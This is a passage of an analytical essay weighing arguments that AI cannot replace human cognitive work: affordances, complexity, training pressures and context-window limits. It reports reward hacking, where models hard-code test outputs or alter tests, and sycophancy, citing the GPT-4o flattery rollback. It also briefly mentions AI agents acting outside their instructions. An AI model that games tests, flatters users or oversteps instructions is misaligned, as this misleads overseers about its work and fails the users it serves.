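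López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) take organizational closure seriously, but in *A Matter of Time* they are wary of treating agency as something that simply comes with life. They warn that this risks becoming a form of vitalism, the belief that living things contain something beyond ordinary matter, unless it comes with an account of how agency could emerge gradually from simpler matter. They propose criteria that experiments could test, and they apply them to artificial systems as well as cells. Their approach requires examining how a machine is organised before ruling out that it is an agent.

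Jaeger concedes that computers can simulate self-production, which researchers have known since the work of the mathematician John von Neumann. But he doubts that any simulation could capture everything an organism can do, and predicts that if anyone creates general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory. Roli and colleagues also allow that robots built from living cells might not face the limit they propose, which, like Penrose's, applies only to computers.

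### Whether a procedure can find uses nobody listed

Nobody can list all the prime numbers in advance, because there is no last one, but a short program can find them one after another. So a procedure may be able to generate things that people can't list in advance. Roli and colleagues could answer that uses, unlike primes, have no exact definition. That is a good reason to think that no program can produce a complete list of uses, but no person can produce one either, and someone who wants to open a coconut needs only one use that works.

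Roli and colleagues compare their argument with the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent formal theory of arithmetic can prove every truth about numbers. The comparison supports their critics equally well, because a program can go on proving new truths of arithmetic forever, even though it will never prove them all. Roli and colleagues also acknowledge that relevant statements about numbers that fall outside the theory are exceedingly rare in practice. If useful ideas that algorithms cannot reach are equally rare, computers could still do nearly all cognitive work.

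The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that an algorithm can only deduce things from categories fixed in advance, which Roli and colleagues call its ontology. They give the example of a planning program whose data includes the fact that an engine block can serve as a paperweight. The program can't deduce from this that the block will crack coconuts. It could if someone added that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. But they say the use would then already be implicit in the program's data, so it wouldn't be new.

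This is a fair description of traditional planning programs, but it fits language models badly because nobody writes such lists for them. A model's weights and input determine the arithmetic inside it, but that doesn't mean the model reasons about coconuts by deduction, any more than people reason by deduction because their neurons obey the laws of physics. A person who cracks a coconut on an engine block also knows that the block has hard corners and that hard corners break things. If that knowledge makes a program's discovery mere deduction, then most human improvisation is deduction too.

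Roli and colleagues also compare a program's possibilities to Lego bricks, which can be combined in a vast number of ways, but only as their shapes allow. If a person adds sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can say in advance what is possible. A language model's tokens are much like Lego bricks, but the fixed vocabulary excludes very little. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, including a description of every use of an engine block that anyone could explain at that length. The difficulty is picking out the few useful texts from all the others.

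Jaeger argues that no algorithm can solve this problem of relevance in general. A program searching for a solution has to limit its search to what is relevant, but finding out what is relevant would take another search, and so on without end. People avoid this regress through habits of attention from evolution and experience. Jaeger would say that these habits depend on having needs, but the regress itself doesn't rule out that training could produce habits that work as well.

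### Systems that learn from the world

Roli and colleagues consider the objection that neural networks learn categories nobody gave them. They reply that people still choose the data and the score that training improves, and so fix the network's ontology indirectly. They say the same of robots. In their example, a robot has to open a coconut using only an engine block. It could make random movements and discover that the block is hard and sharp, but it couldn't know that these properties matter and that being able to push the block to the left doesn't. It would have no sign that it was getting closer, so it could succeed only by luck.

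A robot that began with random movements would probably fail, but one guided by a language model can draw on a great deal of text about people breaking things on hard edges. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) describes roughly this kind of system, in which a language model predicts an action's result. The paper defines an affordance as a situation and an action that together are likely to achieve an intent. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to it, but not when the hand is across the room. Roli and colleagues would object that this definition leaves out the robot's needs, but a robot without needs can still make the right prediction and pick up the block.

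People choose the form of the data, but this doesn't determine what the data will contain. A digital camera stores every picture as a grid of numbers, yet it can photograph an animal that nobody knew existed. Similarly, an AI system that keeps receiving text, images and test results can get information its makers never had, although today's models retain little of it after a session.

Roli and colleagues draw some evidence from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce evolution in computers. In a program called Avida, digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete, and some become predators or parasites. Roli and colleagues say such simulations always get stuck at a certain level of complexity, because digital organisms can exploit a "new" food source only if the programmers made it a possible food when they set up the simulation. This reasonably explains why a closed simulation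 stops becoming more complex, but it is much weaker evidence about systems that take in information from the outside world.

Another objection is that AI systems often surprise their makers. Roli and colleagues reply that a chess program can surprise its opponent even though its moves follow strictly from its rules. They are right that surprise alone proves little, but they could say the same about anything an AI system discovers, which makes their claim hard to test. They also hold that mathematical insight is not algorithmic, and cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his work to stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch. AI systems have now solved open problems in mathematics, so either those problems needed no insight or an algorithm can get the same results without it.

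### Goals that somebody else supplies

Roli and colleagues argue that the whole limitation arises because algorithms can't want anything. But most people at work pursue goals that someone else chose. A translator can translate a contract well even if she has no interest in it. Likewise, a person can give an algorithm a goal if that is all it lacks.

A goal such as "improve the school" leaves open what counts as an improvement and what to give up for it, so whoever does the work has to set smaller goals along the way. Jaeger accepts that an algorithm can select among tasks or objectives without direct human intervention, but he insists that its purposes ultimately come from people. Some AI agents acted outside their instructions in 2026. Whether AI can fully replace people depends less on where a goal first came from than on whether a person has to keep stepping in, because someone who has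 to restate the aim whenever circumstances change is still doing part of the job.

One objection, which Roli and colleagues call "quite serious", is that a sophisticated imitation of agency might be impossible to tell from the real thing. They reply that organizational closure also accounts for how organisms maintain and repair themselves, and that it explains more than treating organisms as devices that turn inputs into outputs. Their reply defends their view of biology, but, as with simulated addition, it doesn't show that the imitation would do worse work.

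Jaeger has kept his view since companies began selling "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, an interview with the podcaster Matthew Sheffield, he said that these models still only reproduce patterns, and that sense arises only when a human user is there. He also said that deciding what is important is not a computational problem. He was restating his position, and he offered no test that the newer models failed.

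### Whether the mind is too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also argue for a limit in principle, but they base it on mathematics. According to the University at Buffalo, where Smith works, their two main reasons are that intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them operate inside a computer. Rapaport (2023) sets out the argument in more detail in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* A shortened version follows.

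1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that can predict the brain's behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can do this for a complex system.

A complex system, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, depends on its long history and not just on its last few states, and averaging its behaviour over time loses information. Any approximate model of it drifts away from reality exponentially fast. They regard turbulence as one of the simplest examples.

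Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university, replies that "no model can do this" may mean either that no known mathematics is adequate or that no mathematics ever could be. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but he thinks their evidence supports only the first. He contrasts this with Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If there were such a program, someone could write a second program that used it to predict whether the second program would stop, and then did the opposite. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They appeal to the difficulty of the problem and to physicists who thought a sufficiently large advance in mathematics impossible, and Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus.

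He also argues that an AI system doesn't need a perfect model. People act on incomplete knowledge and make mistakes, so a machine would only have to perform within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection, and say that mathematics can't capture irregular systems such as the brain at any level of exactness. Weather forecasting counts against so broad a claim. The atmosphere is turbulent and forecast errors grow quickly, but tomorrow's forecast is still useful, and meteorologists correct it as new measurements come in.

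The premise that engineers have to emulate the brain is weaker still. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing how it works, from simulating it, which means only getting the same results. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, forgetting about rockets. Language models already do some cognitive work without being models of anyone's brain. In 2023 Rapaport thought they lacked real abilities to remember, reason and plan, but he argued that nobody had shown that computation can't produce these abilities.

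### What would stay human

Even if the argument from affordances were sound, machines could take over a great deal of work. Jaeger accepts that algorithms outperform people at many well-defined tasks, including complicated scheduling and long mathematical proofs. People would keep the work that requires choosing goals, applying common sense to a particular situation, handling ambiguous or misleading information, and seeing a problem in a new way. For example, legislators would still decide what a law should achieve, detectives would work out which witness was lying, and a scientist might be needed to notice that the field had been asking the wrong question. Many jobs include a little of this work, so people would remain in them even if machines did most of the tasks.

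Improvisation with unfamiliar objects would be a good test of the claim that algorithms can't find new affordances. Roli and colleagues describe someone who stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a wax-soaked rag and some duct tape. Researchers could give AI systems and people many such problems, using objects that did not exist when the systems were trained and solutions that require several new uses in sequence. If the AI systems did as well as people without hints, that would count strongly against the claim. If they kept failing as models improved, the claim would become more plausible. Roli and colleagues could still say that every successful AI answer was implicit in the training data, but they would have to explain why the people's answers were not equally implicit in what those people had learned.

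## What training rewards and what it leaves out

The argument from affordances is about what a machine could ever want. A more modest argument, common among AI researchers, is that the process that makes a mind rewards only some abilities, and the mind becomes reliable at those and stays patchy at everything else.

### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, compares animals with AI systems in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) and in *The space of minds*, published two months later. He writes that an animal has to keep its body alive in a dangerous world, and that natural selection gave it strong drives for power, status and reproduction, along with innate reactions such as fear and disgust. Social animals also put a great deal of effort into working out what others think and whom to trust, and they learn how the world works through curiosity and play.

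Karpathy's list for language models is different. They train mostly by imitating human text. Developers then reward them for solving sets of problems, and companies increasingly choose between versions of a model by which brings more users back each day. He calls the result a ghost, a statistical distillation of what people have written.

He uses these lists to explain why models' abilities are so uneven. Animals face many kinds of task, some of them set by rivals and predators, and failing at any of them can mean death, so selection favoured general ability. Models are under less pressure to be general, because a model isn't eliminated for failing at one task, such as counting the r's in "strawberry".

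*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) shows this unevenness clearly. It tested six leading models on 85 questions, five for each of 17 simple visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered 10.6% correctly, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well at reasoning and coding, answered 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%. OpenAI has since released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Low scores can also come from the software around a model. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers raised one model's score on a set of interactive puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings so that it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed old text instead of dropping it.

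Karpathy's explanation of why animals are general is weaker. Natural selection acts against failure only at tasks that an animal meets. A frog can starve among dead flies because it snaps only at moving ones, and few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. Still, the comparison supports the claim that broad pressures tend to produce broad abilities. Developers can broaden the pressures on a model by adding tasks to its training, so its gaps are a limit of present systems unless there are tasks that nobody can add.

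### Learning from text and learning from consequences

*Animals vs Ghosts* is a reply to Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning pioneer and Turing Award winner who regards language models as a dead end. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that learning means trying something, seeing what happens and changing as a result. Text instead provides examples to copy of what people did in particular situations. In his view, a model that imitates text has taken no action in the world and has no goal to judge an action by, so nothing makes one response better than another. It learns to predict what people would say rather than what would happen.

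Patel objected that a model that reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because the consequences of an assumption can be calculated, whereas people have to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by observing them.

*GlobeBench* (2026) asks models to predict the outcome of an action in a simulated environment, which is close to the ability Sutton says they lack. The four models that did best when an action failed or was blocked passed 83% to 94% of those cases, but only 19% to 45% of the cases where the action succeeded. The 20 models tested predicted an error for only 1.2% of the actions that succeeded, so the high scores on failed actions didn't come from expecting errors everywhere. The models could usually tell whether an action would work,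 but they were much worse at predicting exactly what it would change. Sutton is therefore wrong if he means that models can't predict events at all, though they still do it badly.

Karpathy answers Sutton by pointing out that reinforcement learning can do nothing until the learner earns a reward. A network with random weights, choosing among 50,000 tokens, would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. A newborn zebra would have a similar problem if it had to learn to run by twitching its muscles at random, but like Zador's colt, it is born ready to run. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," Karpathy writes. Erdil's point about the genome counts against this comparison, since evolution passed on a way of learning more than a store of knowledge. But Karpathy needs only the weaker claim that a pretrained network sometimes earns a reward.

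The AI researcher Andrew Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, adds that learning from text saves computation. Text passes on what evolution and culture have already produced, as when physicists learn calculus from a book instead of rediscovering it. He estimates that relearning all of this from scratch could take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, compared with about 10²⁶ for training a current model. Shulman and Bostrom also estimate that rerunning evolution would take far more computation than is feasible.

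This is a good reply to anyone who wants to discard human knowledge, but it is less effective against Sutton, whose examples are infants and squirrels, neither of which starts from nothing. Trask also overstates what text carries when he writes that every sentence encodes millions of years of evolution. A sentence records what someone with an evolved brain concluded, but not how that brain is designed or how it learns. Text can therefore convey many results without conveying how to produce new ones.

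The results matter a lot for office work, because most of what employers pay accountants for depends on language and schooling. Sutton points out that squirrels don't go to school, and he considers language a thin veneer on abilities that people share with other animals.

When Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience later, Sutton agreed that this isn't a bad approach in principle. His doubts come from the history of the field. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that learn from more computation. A standard example is the board game Go, where AlphaZero, which learned without any human games, beat AlphaGo, which had started from them. Karpathy replies that Go is a small, closed world and that nobody has found an equivalent for the messy real world. Sutton is now trying to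 find one. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has cofounded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He is predicting that another method will win, which leaves open how far the present one can go.

### What predicting text leaves behind

Pretraining reduces −log *p* for each token. Over a text made of the tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, these amounts add up to the loss:

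*L* = −Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁)

Each probability depends on all the tokens before position *t*. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token it gave 1% adds 4.6. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) presents the task in terms of the probability of the whole text, which is the product of the token probabilities. The formula contains no term for whether the text is true or useful.

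In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked how training a model to predict the next word shapes its behavior on other tasks. They compared the problem to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright on a spine that evolved for four legs. Their main prediction was that models would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

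GPT-4's accuracy on two simple tasks depended on how probable the correct answer was. One task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding means moving every letter back by that number, which is equally simple for any message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The other task was reversing the order of a list of words, where its accuracy was 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

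GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places appear in internet text over a hundred times as often as ciphers that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with the common shift as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it gave a wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

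These errors may occur because the model works out the letters only roughly. Several sentences then fit what it has computed, and it outputs the one people are most likely to write. If it decoded the letters perfectly, only one sentence would fit, so probability would make no difference.

A year later the same researchers tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning on reasoning (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, though it did almost as well on the hardest messages as GPT-4 had done on the easy ones. The disadvantage on rare tasks nearly vanished. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time and from the first letters 100% of the time, though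 it used far more tokens on the rarer version. The disadvantage returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking it to sort words that all began with *i* into reverse alphabetical order.

The evidence on newer models is less direct. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small models from Google and Meta random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Nothing in a random string favours any shift, yet each model preferred some shifts, and the preferences differed between models. This shows that the models have preferences when they have no evidence, but not that those preferences override evidence. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a frontier model could count up to 89 items when commas separated them but only up to 19 when section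 signs did. The difference might come from familiarity, since lists with commas are far more common, or from how the software splits the symbols into tokens.

The weakness hardly matters any more for ciphers and arithmetic, because an AI system can write and run a short program, as McCoy and colleagues suggest. It would matter more in work that no short program can do. For example, a lawyer reviewing a contract that is standard except for one odd clause is paid to notice that clause, but an AI system that favours probable text might read it as the usual wording. Cipher experiments can't show whether current models make this mistake more often than tired lawyers do.

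### Answers that a program can check

Developers can reward correct answers only if they can recognise them. In mathematics, a program can compare a final number with the known solution or check a formal proof. In software, it can run the model's code against a set of tests. These checks are quick and inexpensive, so developers can repeat them millions of times. This supports Narayanan's suspicion that fast feedback, more than how long ago a skill evolved, explains why AI has advanced so quickly in these two fields.

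Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. If a developer rewards a model each time its program passes ten tests, the model can earn the reward by writing a correct program. It can also write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected outputs, or alter the tests if it has access to them. If it finds one of these tricks in a single attempt out of thousands, training strengthens the trick just as it would strengthen an honest solution. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it requires no intention to deceive. Karpathy thinks that training on sets of problems pushes models in this direction, towards guessing what the task behind a question is and how to collect the reward.

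A milder failure is reaching the right answer through bad reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that the usual reward depends only on the final output, so it gives a model no incentive to make the intermediate steps robust. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues, who read whole solutions to 455 olympiad-level problems. When o1 gave the right final answer, its solution was fully correct only 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for three other models.

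Those models are now old, and *Stress-Testing* finds in its own experiments that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks in the largest and best models. Better checks also help. A formal proof rules out lucky answers, and *Beyond Correctness* adds a reward for reasoning that a different model can take over halfway and complete correctly. But both remedies need an answer that a program can verify. A program can't verify a recommendation to close a school, so a bad argument for the right decision may go unnoticed until it leads to a wrong decision in a later case.

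### Answers that people like

Most conversation has no single right answer, so developers train models on people's preferences. Raters pick the response they prefer from each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then scores new responses without the raters. Companies also give different versions of a model to different users and keep the version that users return to most.

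People tend to like being agreed with. If they rate agreement above correction, training on their ratings will produce sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Karpathy lists this among the effects of selecting models by their popularity, but he doesn't measure it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, its main model at the time, because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse almost anything they proposed. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the rewards that kept flattery in check. Its trials with users before the release had looked good. The case shows that users can approve of responses that don't serve their interests, but one case can't establish how sycophantic models are in general.

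Flattery is a serious fault in cognitive work, because people often pay for advice to hear what they have missed. Consultants who depend on repeat business face much the same pressure to flatter as AI systems do, and professions try to offset it with licences, liability and independent audits.

### Whether unscored work has to lag

These pressures suggest an argument about judgement in particular.

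1. Training improves what it scores.
2. Nobody can score much of judgement soon or cheaply.
3. So the judgement of AI systems will lag behind their performance on work that people can score.

Both premises are plausible. The result of a decision can take years to appear, and even then nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to. However, the conclusion compares a machine's judgement with its mathematics, not with a person's judgement. Managers also have few results to learn from, and those results come late. A system could be far better than any human at mathematics and only as good as an experienced manager at judging people, and that would be enough for full replacement.

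The conclusion also assumes that judgement can be improved only by scoring it directly. If training on mathematics also improved a model's judgement, the lack of scores for judgement would matter less. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry those gains over to other fields. They also ran a controlled experiment, in which rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematical problems raised its average on four tests unrelated to mathematics from 45.7 to 53.2, while training it to imitate worked solutions written by another model lowered the average to 21.1.

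About 60% of that rise came from one test, which involved answering questions in a conversation and on which the model had initially scored only 10. Its score for following instructions barely moved. A program can mark all four tests automatically, so they aren't examples of work that nobody can score.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. One reward came from a program that checked mathematical answers. The other came from a reward model that scored the whole response without being given the correct answer. They then tested the copies on mathematics and on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two tests of open-ended requests in which another language model compares each response with one from a competing model.

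| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answers checked | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with checked answers made the model much better at open-ended requests. On AlpacaEval, it produced 45% of the gain that training on conversation did, and on Arena-Hard, 71%. In these experiments, though, the benefit leveled off well short of what training on conversation achieved. A similar model trained on 46 times as many prompts with checkable answers reached only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

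The same results weaken the second premise, because a reward model can quickly score work that no program can check. Each training run in the experiment scored about 60,000 responses in roughly three hours, whereas an expert who needs an hour to assess a report would take about thirty years to assess that many. Experts can instead grade a few thousand pieces of work, and a reward model can learn to imitate their grades.

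Such a model learns which work impresses the graders. That may be close to learning what is good when a capable reader can recognise quality, as with a clear explanation or a tactful letter. The graders' approval is a less useful guide to a thirty-year investment plan, because they don't know how things will turn out either and may be more impressed by a confident plan than a sound one. Part of the gain in the table may also reflect shared biases, since one language model provided the rewards and another judged the results. However, Yin and colleagues found that the advantage on Arena-Hard remained after they corrected for length and formatting, so those don't fully explain it.

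A model may also acquire judgement during pretraining, before anyone scores its answers. Human text includes court rulings, accident reports, medical case histories and memoirs by ministers who regretted a war. A model can better predict the next sentence of an accident report if it has learned what tends to cause accidents. Yin and colleagues found that training on 1,000 prompts produced most of the improvement in mathematics and coding. So few problems can hardly teach much mathematics, and the training probably drew out ability the model already had. If pretraining gives a model judgement in the same way, a modest amount of imperfect scoring might be enough to draw out that judgement too.

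Text is a skewed record of judgement because people publish their successes more readily than their mistakes and rarely write down the option they nearly chose. Trask argues that most of the knowledge in hospitals, companies and laboratories is still in private records, and he estimates that the world has about a billion times as much digital data as leading models train on. Much of that data must be video, copies and machine logs. Hospital records are a promising exception because they record both the decisions and what happened to the patient.

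If the argument from unscored work is right, AI systems should do well on the technical part of a project and badly on the part that requires judgement. MINT Research describes a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that found this pattern. AI agents worked on research questions and wrote papers, and the researchers who had posed the questions graded the results. The agents completed the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues blamed the agents' poor judgement of what is worth publishing, failure to abandon unpromising approaches, and unimaginative responses to flaws in the research design. A newer OpenAI model repeated nearly all of these failures.

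Two papers are a small sample, and they support the argument less clearly than they seem to. Journals and conferences review very large numbers of research papers, and many of the reviews are public, so whether a result is worth publishing is one of the easier judgements to score. If developers train on those reviews and the failures disappear, AI will have lagged in research because developers had not yet scored that kind of judgement. Decisions that nobody can grade for twenty years would still be harder to train for.

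## How much a model can hold in its context window

A model can use only what is in its weights and its context window, however well developers train it. A long career involves far more information than any window can hold, so AI systems may seem unable to do work that depends on long experience.

### How a model uses its context

In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents what kind of information is relevant to the token, the key represents what kind of information the token can provide, and the value is the information it passes on. To process "it" in "The pump failed because it overheated", the model compares the query for "it" with the key of every token so far. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives a high score when the lists match well. A function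 called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The model then mixes the values in those proportions. If "pump" gets a large share, information about the pump becomes part of how the model represents "it".

Eliav (2026), in *The Cognitive Divergence*, gives the standard formula:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

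*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by √*d* prevents extreme scores when keys have many entries. Language models also block comparisons between each token and later ones.

Attention compares each token with itself and every token before it. The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and so on, so a text of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons, or about *n*²/2. Doubling the length therefore requires about four times as many. A thousand tokens need about 500,000 comparisons in each layer of the model, and a million tokens need about 500 billion.

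The software temporarily stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every token it writes. Each new token needs only its own three lists and one round of comparisons. The stored keys and values take up a lot of fast memory, and they grow in proportion to the length of the text.

The context window has to fit instructions, documents, images and tool results, as well as the model's own answers and intermediate reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, the company's software rejects a request that is too long and cuts off an answer that fills the window. Chat applications may instead drop the oldest messages or have a model replace them with a summary.

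### Advertised and usable length

GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens in 2020, while most leading models in late 2026 hold about a million. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for all four of its current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to the small Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* reports that Google's model card for Gemini 4 Neon gives a million. Meta claims the same for its smallest model, Muse Ember, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

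A few models accept more. Eliav lists two million tokens for xAI's Grok 4.20 and ten million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The start-up Subquadratic launched a model with a twelve-million-token window in May 2026 and another with four million in December. The company uses sparse attention, which saves computation by comparing each token with only some of the others (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*).

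These figures measure how much text a model accepts, not how much it uses well. Subquadratic's chief executive told Dotson that the businesses it works with typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. He has a product to sell, but Eliav arrives at the same range for how much text leading models can handle while staying close to their best accuracy.

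The easiest test is to hide a fact in a long text and ask the model for it. Google Cloud's *Long context* claims that Gemini's retrieval is more than 99% accurate. A harder test called MRCR places several nearly identical requests in a long conversation, such as eight requests for a poem on the same subject, and asks for the answer to one of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives MRCR results for that model and several others, including three models with scores at two conversation lengths. These three averaged 67% to 85% on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens, but scored 22% to 27% at a million tokens.

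Models also get worse at answering ordinary questions about documents as the context gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All of them did worse at the longer length, with a median drop of 10.4 percentage points. Most also became more likely to make up answers about things the documents didn't mention. Llama 4 Scout's rate of made-up answers rose from 44% to 52%, even though 128,000 tokens is little more than 1% of its advertised context window.

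How much text a model can use well depends on the task. *LEAPS* (2026) distinguishes recall from state tracking, or working out how things stand after a series of changes. As texts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall held fairly steady while state tracking declined, because a model that misses one change can get the final result wrong. For example, a model may find every work order for a valve and still be wrong about whether the valve is now open. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did quite well at first, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks got harder.

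Gemini 4 Neon provides the best evidence that performance need not decline steeply on long texts. Google reports that it scored 95.2% on GraphWalks, which requires following links between items scattered through 256,000 to a million tokens. This is the company's own figure for an artificial puzzle, and it doesn't show how well Neon would handle a disorderly archive.

Early research also found that models made the least use of text in the middle of their context. Eliav describes a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which accuracy fell by more than 30% when the relevant passage was in the middle. *General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in the recent models DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, with texts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. That comparison didn't include the leading models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so the effect may be weaker in those. Eliav attributes the pattern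 to a common way of encoding position that weakens the match between distant tokens. That could explain why models use the end of a text well, but not why they do better with the beginning than with the middle.

### What people hold in mind

Rowe argues in *Human cognition has the same limitations we criticise in LLMs* that people also have a context window, because they lose track of long discussions and discard what came earlier. This is a fair description of working memory, the small store that people use while thinking. Eliav cites research that puts its capacity at three to five items. Experts can fit more into each item. Rowe mentions chess masters, who see a familiar arrangement of pieces as a single unit. Still, nobody can keep 2,500 pages in mind word for word, so machines are far ahead by this measure.

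People make up for this with long-term memory, which covers decades but is selective. They tend to remember the gist of what was important, surprising or frequent, and forget most of the wording. A new event can also remind them of an old one without a deliberate search. A burst water main, for example, might remind an engineer of one she saw ten years ago. Rowe points out that people also fill gaps with plausible details and mistake them for real memories. A model's weights also contain a great deal of knowledge without its exact wording, but the work the model does this year adds nothing to them.

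Eliav, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares context windows with human attention instead. For 2026, Eliav multiplies the 284 seconds a person spends reading a document by a reading speed of 5.28 tokens a second and a comprehension factor of 1.2, which gives an "effective context span" of about 1,800 tokens. Grok 4.20's window is more than 1,100 times as large. The ratio falls to between 56 and 111 if only the 100,000 to 200,000 tokens that Eliav thinks leading models use well are counted.

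Only the reading speed was measured directly. Eliav estimated the other two numbers, partly from observations of office workers that ended in 2020. By then, their time on one screen before switching had levelled off at about 47 seconds. The paper's formula for the growth of context windows doesn't match its data. Starting from 512 tokens in 2017, growth of 0.59 a year gives about 100,000 tokens in 2026 rather than two million.

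Eliav acknowledges a more basic problem with the comparison, which sets the most text a machine can accept against what a person typically reads. At the paper's own reading speed, someone reading a case file for eight hours would get through about 150,000 tokens, which is within the range that Eliav thinks models use well. The reader wouldn't remember all of it, but the figure of 1,800 doesn't measure memory either. It mainly reflects an assumption about how long office workers spend on a document, so it is a poor measure of what they know after years in a job.

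### Thirty years in tokens

By a rough estimate, the engineer who plans a city's pipe replacements could read and hear hundreds of millions of tokens over her career. Suppose she works 220 days a year and spends two hours a day reading and two hours listening to colleagues and contractors. Eliav cites an analysis of 190 studies that found an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, and 150 words a minute is a reasonable guess for speech. She would take in about 47,000 words a day, or 307 million in thirty years. That is about 410 million tokens at Eliav's rate of 1.33 tokens per word, or between 380 and 510 million using Google's *Understand and count tokens*, which equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words.

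A million-token window would fill up in sixteen working days, and Subquadratic's twelve-million-token window would fill up in less than eleven months. The estimate leaves out everything she sees on site. Even if she read and listened for half as long, the total would be about 17 times the largest of these windows.

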